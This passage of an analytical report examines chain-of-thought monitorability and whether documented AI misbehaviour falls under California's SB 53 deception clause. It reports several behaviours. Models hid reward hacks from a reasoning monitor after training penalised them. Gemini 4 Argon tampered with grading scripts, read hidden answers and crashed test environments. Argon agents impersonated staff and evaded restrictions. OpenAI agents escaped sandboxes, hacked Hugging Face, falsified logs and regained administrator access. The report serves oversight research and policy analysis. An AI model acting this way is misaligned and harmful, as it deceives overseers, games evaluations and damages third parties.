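The necessity argument also weakens as models improve, because a better model can do more before it has to write anything. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In one of AISI's results, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit was about six minutes for the earlier models that AISI tested.

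Math problems that take a student forty minutes aren't directly comparable to deceptions that take forty minutes to plan. But if the trend is similar for planning, a model can now plan a wider range of schemes without writing out its reasoning.

A model could also write at length and choose what to leave out. AISI asked models to omit specified content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they would do this unprompted.

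Gemini may be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In a comment in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points to a benchmark that measures this ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than every current model as of October 2026, and even weaker Gemini models generally did better than OpenAI's. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ability went unnoticed. A forum comment is weak evidence, and having the ability doesn't mean that Gemini uses it against Google, but it gives Google more reason than some of its competitors to check.

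OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both trends to ordinary development. Models can reason more without writing when their base models predict text better or when their design changes in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

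Google also expects that reading a model's visible reasoning will not be enough once models learn to hide it. Shah and Flynn write that Google will then have to analyze behavior and perhaps inspect the model's internal workings. Until then, Google can at least avoid making the problem worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and other organizations, warned that oversight based on visible reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

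### The penalty that Google applied by accident

One such decision is whether to penalize a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Google has evidence from its own training of what can happen. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. The shortcuts were reward hacks, or ways of gaming the grader. Cheng quotes the passage of the Argon report that gives the results, and its percentages measure different things:

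| Measure | Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts | Down 61% | How often hacking-related terms appeared, relative to the start |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% | How often features associated with hacking appeared, relative to the start |
| Silent hacks | From 11.2% to 36.4% | Share of all reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning |

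Silent hacks probably increased by more than open ones decreased, so the 61% fall alone could give the false impression that the penalty had worked. If the model produced 1,000 hacks in some period at the start of training, 112 were silent and 888 were open. If the number of hacks then rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there were 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silent and 801 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10%.

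On these assumptions, therefore, the 61% can't be the fall in the number of openly discussed hacks. If it were, only 346 open hacks would have remained, and with 36.4% of hacks silent, the total would have been about 545. Such a large decrease doesn't fit the growing signs of hacking. More likely, the model mentioned most of its hacks to the end but wrote much less about them.

In a hypothetical scoring scheme, passing the tests earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and a grader that reads the reasoning deducts 0.8 if the model discusses exploiting the tests. A model that passes by exploiting the tests then scores 0.2 if it discusses the hack in its reasoning and 1 if it doesn't, while an honest failure scores 0. Training therefore teaches the model to stop mentioning the hack. A penalty based on the code itself would lower both hacking scores equally.

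In a similar Google run where the grader could not see the model's thoughts, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the fall, as does OpenAI's earlier experiment, in which a penalized model hid its intent and mostly kept misbehaving. However, Google's single pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a model like Argon.

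Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Such penalties would make monitoring less effective. At the start of the run, a monitor that recognized every hack the model discussed in its reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine. By the end, the same monitor would have missed more than one in three, and the drop in alerts would have made the model look better behaved.

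The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published the argument that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results, might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. That could be true of a method that changes the model's aims as well as its wording, but Google's run shows no sign that a simple penalty changes the aims. Google can also act on what a monitor finds without penalizing the reasoning. If the reasoning reveals a gap in the tests, engineers can fix the tests so that the hack is no longer rewarded, whether or not the model mentions it.

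### Nine real deceptions in 1,009 alerts

False alarms, described earlier, are a problem even for a monitor that can read everything it needs. Google's prototype has already reviewed a million coding tasks, so suppose a monitor reviews a million agent runs, ten of which involve real deception. Suppose also that it catches 90% of the deceptive runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
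|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest runs | About 1,000 | About 998,990 | 999,990 |

About 9 of the 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real, so an alert is not proof of deception. It is still very informative, because it raises the chance that a run is deceptive from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112.

In general, if b is the share of runs that are deceptive, r the monitor's recall and f its false alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

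r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

If b is 1 in 100,000, Google would have to cut false alarms to about 9 per million honest runs for half of the alerts to be real. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only one real alert alongside the thousand false ones.

At 15 minutes each, the 1,009 alerts would take a person about 250 hours to review. A second monitor that kept eight of the nine real alerts and only 2% of the false ones would leave 28 to review, more than a quarter of them real. To achieve this, the second monitor would need information the first one lacked, such as the files the agent changed. If both read the same chain of thought, the same misleading explanation might cause both to miss the deception.

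Many of the thousand false alarms would still be useful, because staff would want to know if an agent deleted the wrong data by mistake. Shah and Flynn found that most flagged events came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, as one would expect if real deception was rare among those million tasks, but this doesn't show how much deception the monitor missed.

The missed run in the table may be a minor loss if the ten deceptions come from one model with one bad tendency. If the monitor had an independent 90% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all ten would be one in ten billion, and a single catch could lead investigators to the rest. But the chances might not be independent. A model that had learned never to write about this kind of deception could get all ten past the monitor, even if the monitor had 90% recall in tests on models that did write about it.

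### What written reasoning can show under the deception clause

A reviewer has to establish what the model did, and whether it meets the clause's conditions for a critical safety incident, before an alert triggers SB 53's reporting duties and Google's own procedure. The chain of thought is most useful for establishing whether the model used deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which is the condition that is hardest to prove from actions.

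*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes reasoning of this kind in an agent from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, its data science platform. After an unexpected response from a tool, Gemini 3 wrote in its chain of thought that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, concealed this in its answer to the user, and reasoned about the concealment and about what evaluators could observe. Such reasoning would be strong evidence of purpose on either reading of "deceptive". But the clause wouldn't cover this case, because Gemini misled a user rather than Google. If an agent inside Google wrote similar reasoning about one of Google's own monitors, Google would struggle to call the false account a mistake.

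Incriminating text can mislead a reviewer as well. A model may consider hiding something and decide against it, so the reviewer must check the log to see what it did next. The model may also have misunderstood its task. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated apparent cases of a model trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained them. A reviewer can check for this by clarifying the instructions and running the task again. If the behavior disappears, the model probably didn't have a lasting aim of escaping oversight.

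Reasoning that doesn't mention hacking is much weaker evidence of honesty than a written plan is of deception. The accidental penalty gives a rough measure of how weak. Assume that 1% of a model's coding attempts are hacks and that honest attempts never mention hacking. At the start of Google's run, when 11.2% of hacks went unmentioned in the reasoning, an attempt whose reasoning didn't mention hacking would have had about a 0.11% chance of being a hack, roughly a ninth of the 1% base rate. By the end, after the penalty had taken effect, the chance would have been about 0.37%, more than a third of the base rate. If a model set out to deceive the monitor and could control what it wrote, the absence of any mention of hacking would be almost no evidence of honesty.

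Google therefore couldn't conclude that an incident fell outside the clause just because the chain of thought contained no deceptive plan. If an agent disabled a log and gave a false reason in its report, that would be evidence of deception even if its reasoning looked innocent.

### Whether leaving out a shortcut is a deceptive technique

A model that makes no false statement but leaves its shortcuts out of its reasoning is a harder case, and SB 53's text doesn't settle whether this is a "deceptive technique". A chain of thought is working text rather than a report, and nobody expects it to contain everything. Before the penalty had any effect, the model in Google's run already left out 11.2% of its hacks, presumably because many of them needed no discussion, and it would be odd to call each of those omissions a technique.

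The additional omissions at the end of training are different, because they developed in response to a grader that read the reasoning. They could qualify under the conduct reading, since they would give Google a false picture that helps the model get past a form of monitoring. They probably wouldn't qualify under the intent reading, because training had made certain words less likely and nothing in the published results suggests that the model planned to mislead anyone. Google could add that its own mistake had taught the model to leave things out, though the clause has no exception for deception that a developer caused.

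The run was almost certainly not reportable under either reading. A small experimental model may not be a frontier model under SB 53, and hacks on training tasks don't by themselves demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The same habit would matter more in a model like Argon, working inside Google with access to important systems, because Google would rely on the model's chain of thought to decide whether to intervene.

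Investigators could test whether such a model omits its shortcuts from its reasoning because of the monitor. They could give it the same tasks under two conditions, one where it has reason to believe that a monitor reads its reasoning and one where it doesn't. If it omitted the shortcuts equally often in both, the omissions would look like a habit. If it discussed them freely only when it thought nobody was reading, Google would have good evidence that the model was withholding them to get past the monitor, and a much weaker argument that the model had used no deceptive technique.

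## Gemini 4 Argon's attempts to interfere with its grading

The accidental penalty affected a small experimental run, but on October 13, 2026, Google also disclosed misconduct by a production model, Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa report that in rare cases during training, Google's monitor caught Argon trying to interfere with its own grading. It tried to alter grading scripts, read answers it should not have seen, and crash a test environment so that a failed run would not receive a score.

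Google attributes the attempted interference to the agent trying too hard to finish the job. Google also had reassuring evidence from honeypot tests, in which Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring.

### What Argon stood to gain

Each act would have given Google a different false impression if it had worked and nobody had noticed.

| Attempt | What Google would have wrongly believed | What Argon would have got past |
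|---|---|---|
| Altering a grading script | The work had earned its score | The grader |
| Reading the answers | Argon had solved the problem itself | Whatever kept the answers from it |
| Crashing the test environment | A technical fault had ended the run | The score for a failure |

A model gains from the first two because they turn a likely failure into a pass. The benefit of a crash depends on how the training program treats runs without a score. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's score with the average for that task. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and four of ten scored attempts pass, so the average is 0.4. Each pass then counts as +0.6 and becomes more likely, while each failure counts as −0.4 and becomes less likely. If an eleventh attempt crashes and the program ignores it, it counts as 0. Crashing is therefore worse than passing but better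 than failing, so over many rounds training can shift a model from honest failures toward crashes.

Developers can remove this incentive by scoring every crashed run as a failure, but this would also penalize good attempts that crashed because of a fault in the developer's own equipment.

Google's explanation fits the first two acts better than the third. An agent that alters a script or copies the answers at least gets its task marked as done. When Argon tried to crash the environment, the run had already failed, and a crash would only have kept that failure off the record. A simpler explanation for all three acts is that training on scores had taught Argon to protect its score. This doesn't require Argon to have any aim beyond the task, but it is less reassuring than excessive diligence because a model that protects its score has an incentive to hide its failures.

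### How common the behavior was

Google calls the cases rare, but a model that tampered with its grading in one of every 100,000 attempts would still do so 500 times in 50 million attempts. The monitor may also have missed some cases, especially any that Argon never mentioned in its reasoning.

Google reports that Argon attempted shortcuts or cheating at a rate of 2% on coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming tasks. This category is broader than interference with grading. If the rate is a share of all attempts, cheating could have raised Argon's score by at most two percentage points, if every instance succeeded on a task that Argon would otherwise have failed.

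The 2% rate matters more when Argon works as an agent. If the benchmark rate carried over to ordinary work, a programmer who gave it 50 tasks a day could expect about one attempted shortcut a day. The rate might not carry over, because benchmark tasks come with automated tests that a model can exploit and much ordinary work doesn't. Most shortcuts are also milder than tampering with a grader. Returning the expected test answers, as in the leap-year example, leaves the tests intact.

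### The honeypot results

Argon's good behavior in the honeypot tests is evidence against the most worrying explanation, that it tampers with graders because it has a general goal of escaping oversight. A model with that goal would probably also try to disable a safety monitor when given the chance.

But the two findings concern different targets. Training gives a model a direct incentive to tamper with the program that scores it, but not with a safety monitor, unless doing so would raise its score. A model that tampers only to raise its score could therefore attack graders during training and leave monitors alone in every honeypot where attacking them wouldn't help its score. A better test of Google's explanation would be a honeypot in which disabling the monitor also turns a failing run into a passing one.

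Google DeepMind's paper *AutoHoney* presents an automated system that builds realistic honeypots by placing opportunities for sabotage in real codebases instead of artificial test settings. Using four production codebases, the researchers gave several frontier models conflicting goals through instructions, planted documentation, or cues in the code. They then varied the situation to see what made scheming more common.

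Whether a model had a goal affected scheming more than what the goal was. Models schemed substantially even for arbitrary goals, such as promoting mechanical pencils or funding libraries. The severity of the threat to the goal and the scope of the task also strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect. Models usually schemed less when they recognized a test, though some still schemed.

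These results limit what we can conclude from a clean honeypot record. A model that leaves the monitors alone when it has no competing goal might behave differently once it gets one from an instruction or a document in its files. The *AutoHoney* results also suggest a more worrying version of Google's explanation. If a model will scheme to promote mechanical pencils, the goal every agent has of getting its task marked as complete might also be enough to make it scheme.

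Google could investigate Argon's tampering by changing the circumstances of the runs in which it occurred. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* describes an AI agent built for such investigations. In one known scenario, earlier Gemini models summarized a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing them, and they sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs. The investigating agent found that removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate to 0.2%. Removing a description of the model as a powerful AI agent in a sandbox reduced it further.

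Investigators could rerun the same training tasks on Argon with a clear instruction that an honest failure is acceptable. If the tampering almost disappeared, Google's explanation would be much more convincing. If it continued, investigators would have to consider whether Argon had a habit that clear instructions can't correct, or an aim that it brought to the task.

### What Google's decision to release Argon depends on

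Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the TCL, so its framework required a governance body to find the remaining risk acceptable before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses cheating and overreach separately from the overall risk of losing control, but the training incidents are relevant to both assessments.

The incidents count against any argument that Argon is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities, because the model acted against its developer's wishes without anyone telling it to. They give some support to the argument that Google's safeguards would catch misconduct, because the monitor caught them.

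That support depends on how much tampering the monitor missed. Catching 50 of 55 attempts would be a good result, but catching 50 of 500 would mean most of the tampering had gone unnoticed and some had probably earned rewards. To estimate the total, Google could plant known cases of tampering among ordinary runs and count how many the monitor finds.

Both arguments also depend on how far the habit extends beyond graders. A model that learns to tamper with graders might tamper only with them, or it might come to treat checks in general as obstacles. The honeypot results favor the narrower possibility, but they can't establish it if Argon recognized that it was being tested.

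Conclusions about Argon may also soon be outdated. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks later. In his AI newsletter issue *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the announcement largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents, though the review could still be a starting point for examining Carbon. The same is true of the grading incidents. If Google trained Carbon on similar tasks with similar graders, it had reason to look for the same behavior there.

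### An agent that tries too hard outside Google

*谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a November 2026 test of what Argon might do when it could not finish a task. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, told Argon agents never to stop or give up, then asked them for the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The task was impossible because the problems did not exist.

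About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, for administrator passwords and records of benchmark tests. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a hotline so the agents could message its staff. Over the next three hours the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests, more than three a second. In some messages they impersonated real Epoch AI employees, and in others they falsely claimed to be engineers who needed the information.

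Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the unauthorized attacks the next morning, and the two organizations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website. Some agents realized they were using a copy and got back to the real site. When the researchers blocked one route, agents found others. Agents also improvised a message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions.

This extreme test gave Argon an impossible task and ordered it never to give up. Those conditions invite misconduct, so the results don't show how often Argon would behave like this in ordinary work. They do show that the model can deceive people and persistently evade restrictions when its only apparent goal is the one the user gave it. Google may be right that Argon was trying too hard to finish its training tasks, but that wouldn't make the behavior harmless.

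The deception clause almost certainly doesn't cover the Trajectory Labs test. The agents lied to Epoch AI and evaded restrictions set by Trajectory Labs, and neither organization is Argon's developer. The test also appears to fall at least partly within the exemption for evaluations, because the researchers wanted to see whether the agents would break safety limits to complete the task.

### Applying the five conditions to the training incidents

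Argon very probably meets the first condition, which is being a frontier model. Even a version that tampered with a grader partway through reinforcement learning had already used all the computing power that went into its original training.

Some of the acts probably meet the second condition, the use of deceptive techniques against the developer. Under the conduct reading, an altered script or a deliberate crash is deceptive if it gives Google a false result and Argon doesn't disclose what it did. If Argon read the answers, the deceptive act would be presenting them as its own solution. Under the intent reading, Google's staff would need evidence that Argon meant to mislead. A written plan to make the crash look accidental would be good evidence. A plan to avoid a low score would be weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that Argon wanted anyone to believe something false.

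Argon may have described the tampering openly in its chain of thought, which could be how the monitor caught it. If so, Google could fairly argue that the model hid nothing from the monitor, but Argon would still have deceived the grader by giving it false information.

Whether Argon tried to subvert "controls or monitoring" depends on how broadly one reads those words. A grader arguably counts under a broad reading. A narrow reading covers only systems meant to detect misconduct or loss of control, which excludes most graders for coding tasks. Argon's attempt to read the answers may qualify even under the narrow reading if Google had restricted access to the files, because permissions are a standard security control. It would not qualify if the answers were in an open folder.

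The fourth condition, that the conduct occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, is easier to meet, unless Google built the training environment to tempt Argon into tampering. Cheating on coding benchmarks also meets this condition, because those evaluations are designed to measure programming ability rather than to elicit deception.

The exemption has an odd result. If Argon had sabotaged a safety monitor in one of Google's honeypots, that would have been exempt, but its less alarming acts during training, such as tampering with a coding score, could be reportable.

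### Did the incidents demonstrate catastrophic risk?

The fifth condition requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. If this means the act itself must increase the risk, the incidents probably don't qualify. Google caught the attempts it disclosed, and spoiling one training run's score does little direct harm. The risk would increase if the tampering earned rewards, because training would then reinforce it. Google could prevent that in the cases it caught by discarding the scores.

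If an incident only has to reveal an existing risk, the answer depends on how strongly grader tampering is evidence of a dangerous aim. The invented figures used earlier for a very stealthy model gave an estimated risk of 1 in 5,000.

Successful tampering raises a model's score whatever its other aims, so models without any wider aim will often learn to tamper too. If a model that aims to escape oversight is only 1.5 times as likely to tamper with graders as one that doesn't, the estimated risk rises to about 1 in 3,300. If Argon had also erased the evidence and given staff a false explanation, and this combination were 50 times as likely from a model with that aim, the risk would rise to about 1 in 105.

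The second increase would be hard to call immaterial. The first might not matter much to a regulator, but a developer should still want to know about it.

### The case for reporting and the case against

A lawyer arguing that Google had to report would emphasize that Argon really tried to defeat the systems Google uses to measure and shape it. Argon may be able to evade basic oversight, and its attempts happened outside any test designed to provoke them. The clause doesn't require the deception to succeed, so Google couldn't defend itself by saying it caught Argon. The attempted crash is especially useful to this argument because it was meant to keep a failure from being recorded.

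Google's lawyer could reply that Argon was trying to get a better score, and that this is a common and well-understood result of imperfect graders. Google's monitoring worked. Argon may have written openly about what it was doing, and it left the safety monitors alone when it could have sabotaged them. None of the disclosed incidents came close to causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

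On the published facts, Google has the better argument for not reporting, because of the fifth condition. The other four are either met or arguable. The July 2025 draft of the clause did not require any catastrophic risk, so under that draft Google would have found it much harder to justify not reporting.

The most important missing fact is whether Argon did anything in those runs that served mainly to hide its tampering from Google's staff. It might have restored a grading script after using the altered version, deleted a log entry or blamed the crash on a technical fault. If the full records show no such step, the incidents look like crude attempts to get a better score, and Google could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. If the records do show one, the deception would be clear, and Google would have to explain why a model that hid its tampering, and that might be stealthy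 enough to evade basic oversight, did not demonstrate a materially higher risk.

Evidence of concealment alone might not establish the model's motive, because a score-seeking model can also have a reason to hide tampering if discovery would mean losing the reward. Investigators would need to see whether the model still hid its tampering when the score was already final. If it did, score-seeking would no longer be enough to explain the concealment.

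It is not publicly known whether Google reported any of these incidents to California. Developers can file reports with Cal OES confidentially, so the absence of a public report is not evidence that Google didn't file one. Publishing the incidents doesn't settle the question either, since Google could have done so after filing a report or after concluding that none was necessary.

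## The OpenAI agent incidents of July 2026 as a comparison

Google has published only a short account of Argon's tampering. Much more is known about two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, one at Hugging Face and one on OpenAI's own research systems. SB 53 applies to OpenAI too, so its deception clause can be tested against the fuller facts of these incidents.

### From an impossible task to a break-in

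The attack on Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test in sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

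Many of the 898 tasks appear to be impossible, and 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that a shared internal service let them leave notes for agents in other sandboxes. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied about 1,300 of the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

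The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the grader to check their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most joined the attack to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

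Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The attackers reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

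By then agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. According to a later OpenAI account, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *AI #195*, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers that day, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR's investigation did not cover events after July 13, so the public account of this second break-in comes mainly from OpenAI.

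### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Nobody died or was injured in either event, and no catastrophe followed, so only the deception clause could have made them reportable. Its five conditions apply differently to each:

| Condition | Hugging Face attack | Break-in at OpenAI on July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Probably met | Probably met |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Met by falsified records, but not by the attack itself | Depends on whether false credentials count |
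| Aim of subverting controls or monitoring | Probably met | Met |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | Probably met | Probably met |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Arguable |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandboxes by exploiting software flaws, so they subverted a control without telling anyone anything false. Some also submitted harmful changes to Hugging Face under bland, misleading descriptions, but those descriptions deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

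The agents' treatment of their own records comes closer to the conduct the clause describes. At least 20% of the agents METR studied were clearly interested in tampering with these records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the falsification method, though METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Agents also frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, including some of OpenAI's.

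These agents wrote that they wanted to fool the grader, so their conduct was deceptive even if deception requires intent. Google has published no comparable reasoning from Argon. OpenAI could answer that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, but a company that relies on automated checks can be deceived through them. The agents also believed this check was meant to catch cheating, which makes it monitoring even in the narrow sense. Subverting a check that didn't exist sounds odd, but the clause doesn't seem to require success.

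OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found falsified entries in the records OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's monitors may read a different log. If they read the same records, the agents carried out their plan to put false information into the developer's monitoring.

On July 19, the agents used administrator credentials that nobody at OpenAI had issued to them. Under the conduct reading, that could be a deceptive technique, because OpenAI's systems accepted the credentials as genuine and treated the agents as authorized. But the same reasoning would cover most break-ins that use stolen or forged credentials, which may be more than the legislature intended. The altered settings would be a clearer case if the agents had left them in place without disclosing them, since OpenAI might then have trusted results from a test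 the agents had changed. Retrieving the grading code did not by itself deceive anyone. OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe any attempt on July 19 to hide these actions from staff.

### A test of hacking is not a test of deception

Both events happened during evaluations, so OpenAI's obvious defense is the exemption for tests designed to elicit the behavior. It could argue that hacking consists largely of getting past controls and involves tricking computers, and that it had switched off safeguards to see what the models would do.

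The facts don't support this very well. The instructions permitted agents to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Neither falsifying records nor attacking a real company was part of the skill being measured. OpenAI called the models' actions unintended, and it shut the test down and began an investigation rather than treating the result as a success. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exemption arguably didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack.

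The exemption's purpose, to avoid discouraging tests for deception, supports the same conclusion. When a hacking test produces falsified records, the developer has found something it wasn't looking for, and the state has more reason to want to know about it.

A narrow exemption could make companies more reluctant to run the hacking tests they need, though they can reduce their legal risk with better sandboxes. They might also be tempted to add "deception" to the stated purpose of every test, but a court would probably want evidence that the test was really built to provoke and measure deception.

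OpenAI's case for the exemption is even weaker for the July 19 incident. The systems that run and grade a test are not part of the test's target, so altering them resembles the earlier example of a model that passes a stealth test and then changes the real record of its results.

### Which event demonstrated more risk?

The attack on Hugging Face was an unsupervised cyberattack, which SB 53 lists as one of the ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The agents had administrator-level access to several parts of the company's infrastructure less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on its servers. Agents that can do this to a technology company might do far more damage to a hospital network or an electricity supplier.

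But the clause requires the deception to demonstrate the increased risk. The falsified records that METR found were small experiments, and nothing suggests that agents used them to conceal the attack from OpenAI. The dangerous conduct and the deception of OpenAI were mostly separate. A lawyer for the state could reply that both were part of one effort, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the grader. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI's is probably better.

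The break-in on July 19 is the stronger candidate for a report. Any deception there served to get past OpenAI's own controls, and the statute also lists evading a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could come about. An agent that can change evaluation settings could make a dangerous model look safe, so the potential harm is much greater than one false score. Some facts weigh against reporting: a security tool raised an alert the same day, staff removed the access, and OpenAI found no effect on customer data or products. The agents may also have been acting only to get a better score. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the full records showed that the agents had tried to hide the changed settings from OpenAI's staff.

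### What California has done about it

It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES, and if so, when and under which kind of incident. In its account of its response, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face and the maker of the software its agents had exploited, but doesn't mention Cal OES. This is weak evidence that it didn't file, because developers can file confidentially.

Snow, the Cal OES deputy director, said that in his view the attack fell below the threshold. Sixteen days later, METR and OpenAI published their detailed findings, including those on falsified records. Mission Local reported his statement as being about the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how Cal OES would classify the July 19 break-in.

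Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 16 lawsuit relies on the unfair competition and public nuisance laws mentioned earlier and doesn't appear to depend on SB 53. Xinhua reports that it seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) focuses on allegations that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and obstructed the state's investigation. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53.

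Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble the deception clause. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this covertly during real work, their conduct would fit the words "controls or monitoring" better than either July event, but it would still have to demonstrate catastrophic risk to meet the clause.

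According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 public. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If that is right, other developers may have similar incidents in their records, whether or not they have found them.

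### A company can report only what it notices

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. The responders then took the service offline. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board running the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

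In these cases OpenAI had the evidence but didn't recognize its importance. Leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. METR later reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring also had gaps, including reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI was not monitoring when METR began testing.

A developer has to report a critical safety incident only after discovering it, so the duty depends on how much of its models' activity the developer monitors. For example, two companies might each have ten reportable incidents of deception by their models in a year, with six in training, two in evaluations and two in internal use. If both companies' monitors catch 90% of the deception in the activity they cover, a company that monitors only internal use can expect to discover 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 incidents, while one that monitors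 everything can expect to discover 0.9 × 10 = 9. The company that monitors everything would then report five times as many incidents and look more dangerous in the state's records, even though deception was equally common at both.

Better monitoring can also help a company discover incidents sooner. OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also searched millions of past training and evaluation runs, and found that some cheating had been rewarded in training and that cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the research model. A company that did not search its past runs would have had fewer findings to consider reporting.

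### What carries over to Google

Almost the same legal questions would arise if Gemini broke out of one of Google's hacking tests and deceived Google to get past its controls. Google couldn't then safely rely on the evaluation exemption. It also couldn't treat Snow's statement, which was an informal view of different facts, as a precedent.

The conditions that led to the attack aren't unique to OpenAI either. In the Trajectory Labs test, Argon agents with an impossible task improvised a message board and kept evading restrictions. METR notes that other companies' agents have built similar boards. Google can reduce this risk by checking that tasks are possible before giving them to persistent agents and by accepting honest reports of failure.

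The frequency of this behavior in OpenAI's agents can't be applied to Gemini. OpenAI's research model was unusually persistent, and some agents had enough compute to work for days. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. There is also no public evidence that Gemini has broken into Google's systems. Google's monitor caught Argon's tampering during training, the stage where METR found OpenAI's monitoring coverage lacking, but Google hasn't published the share of its training runs that it monitors.

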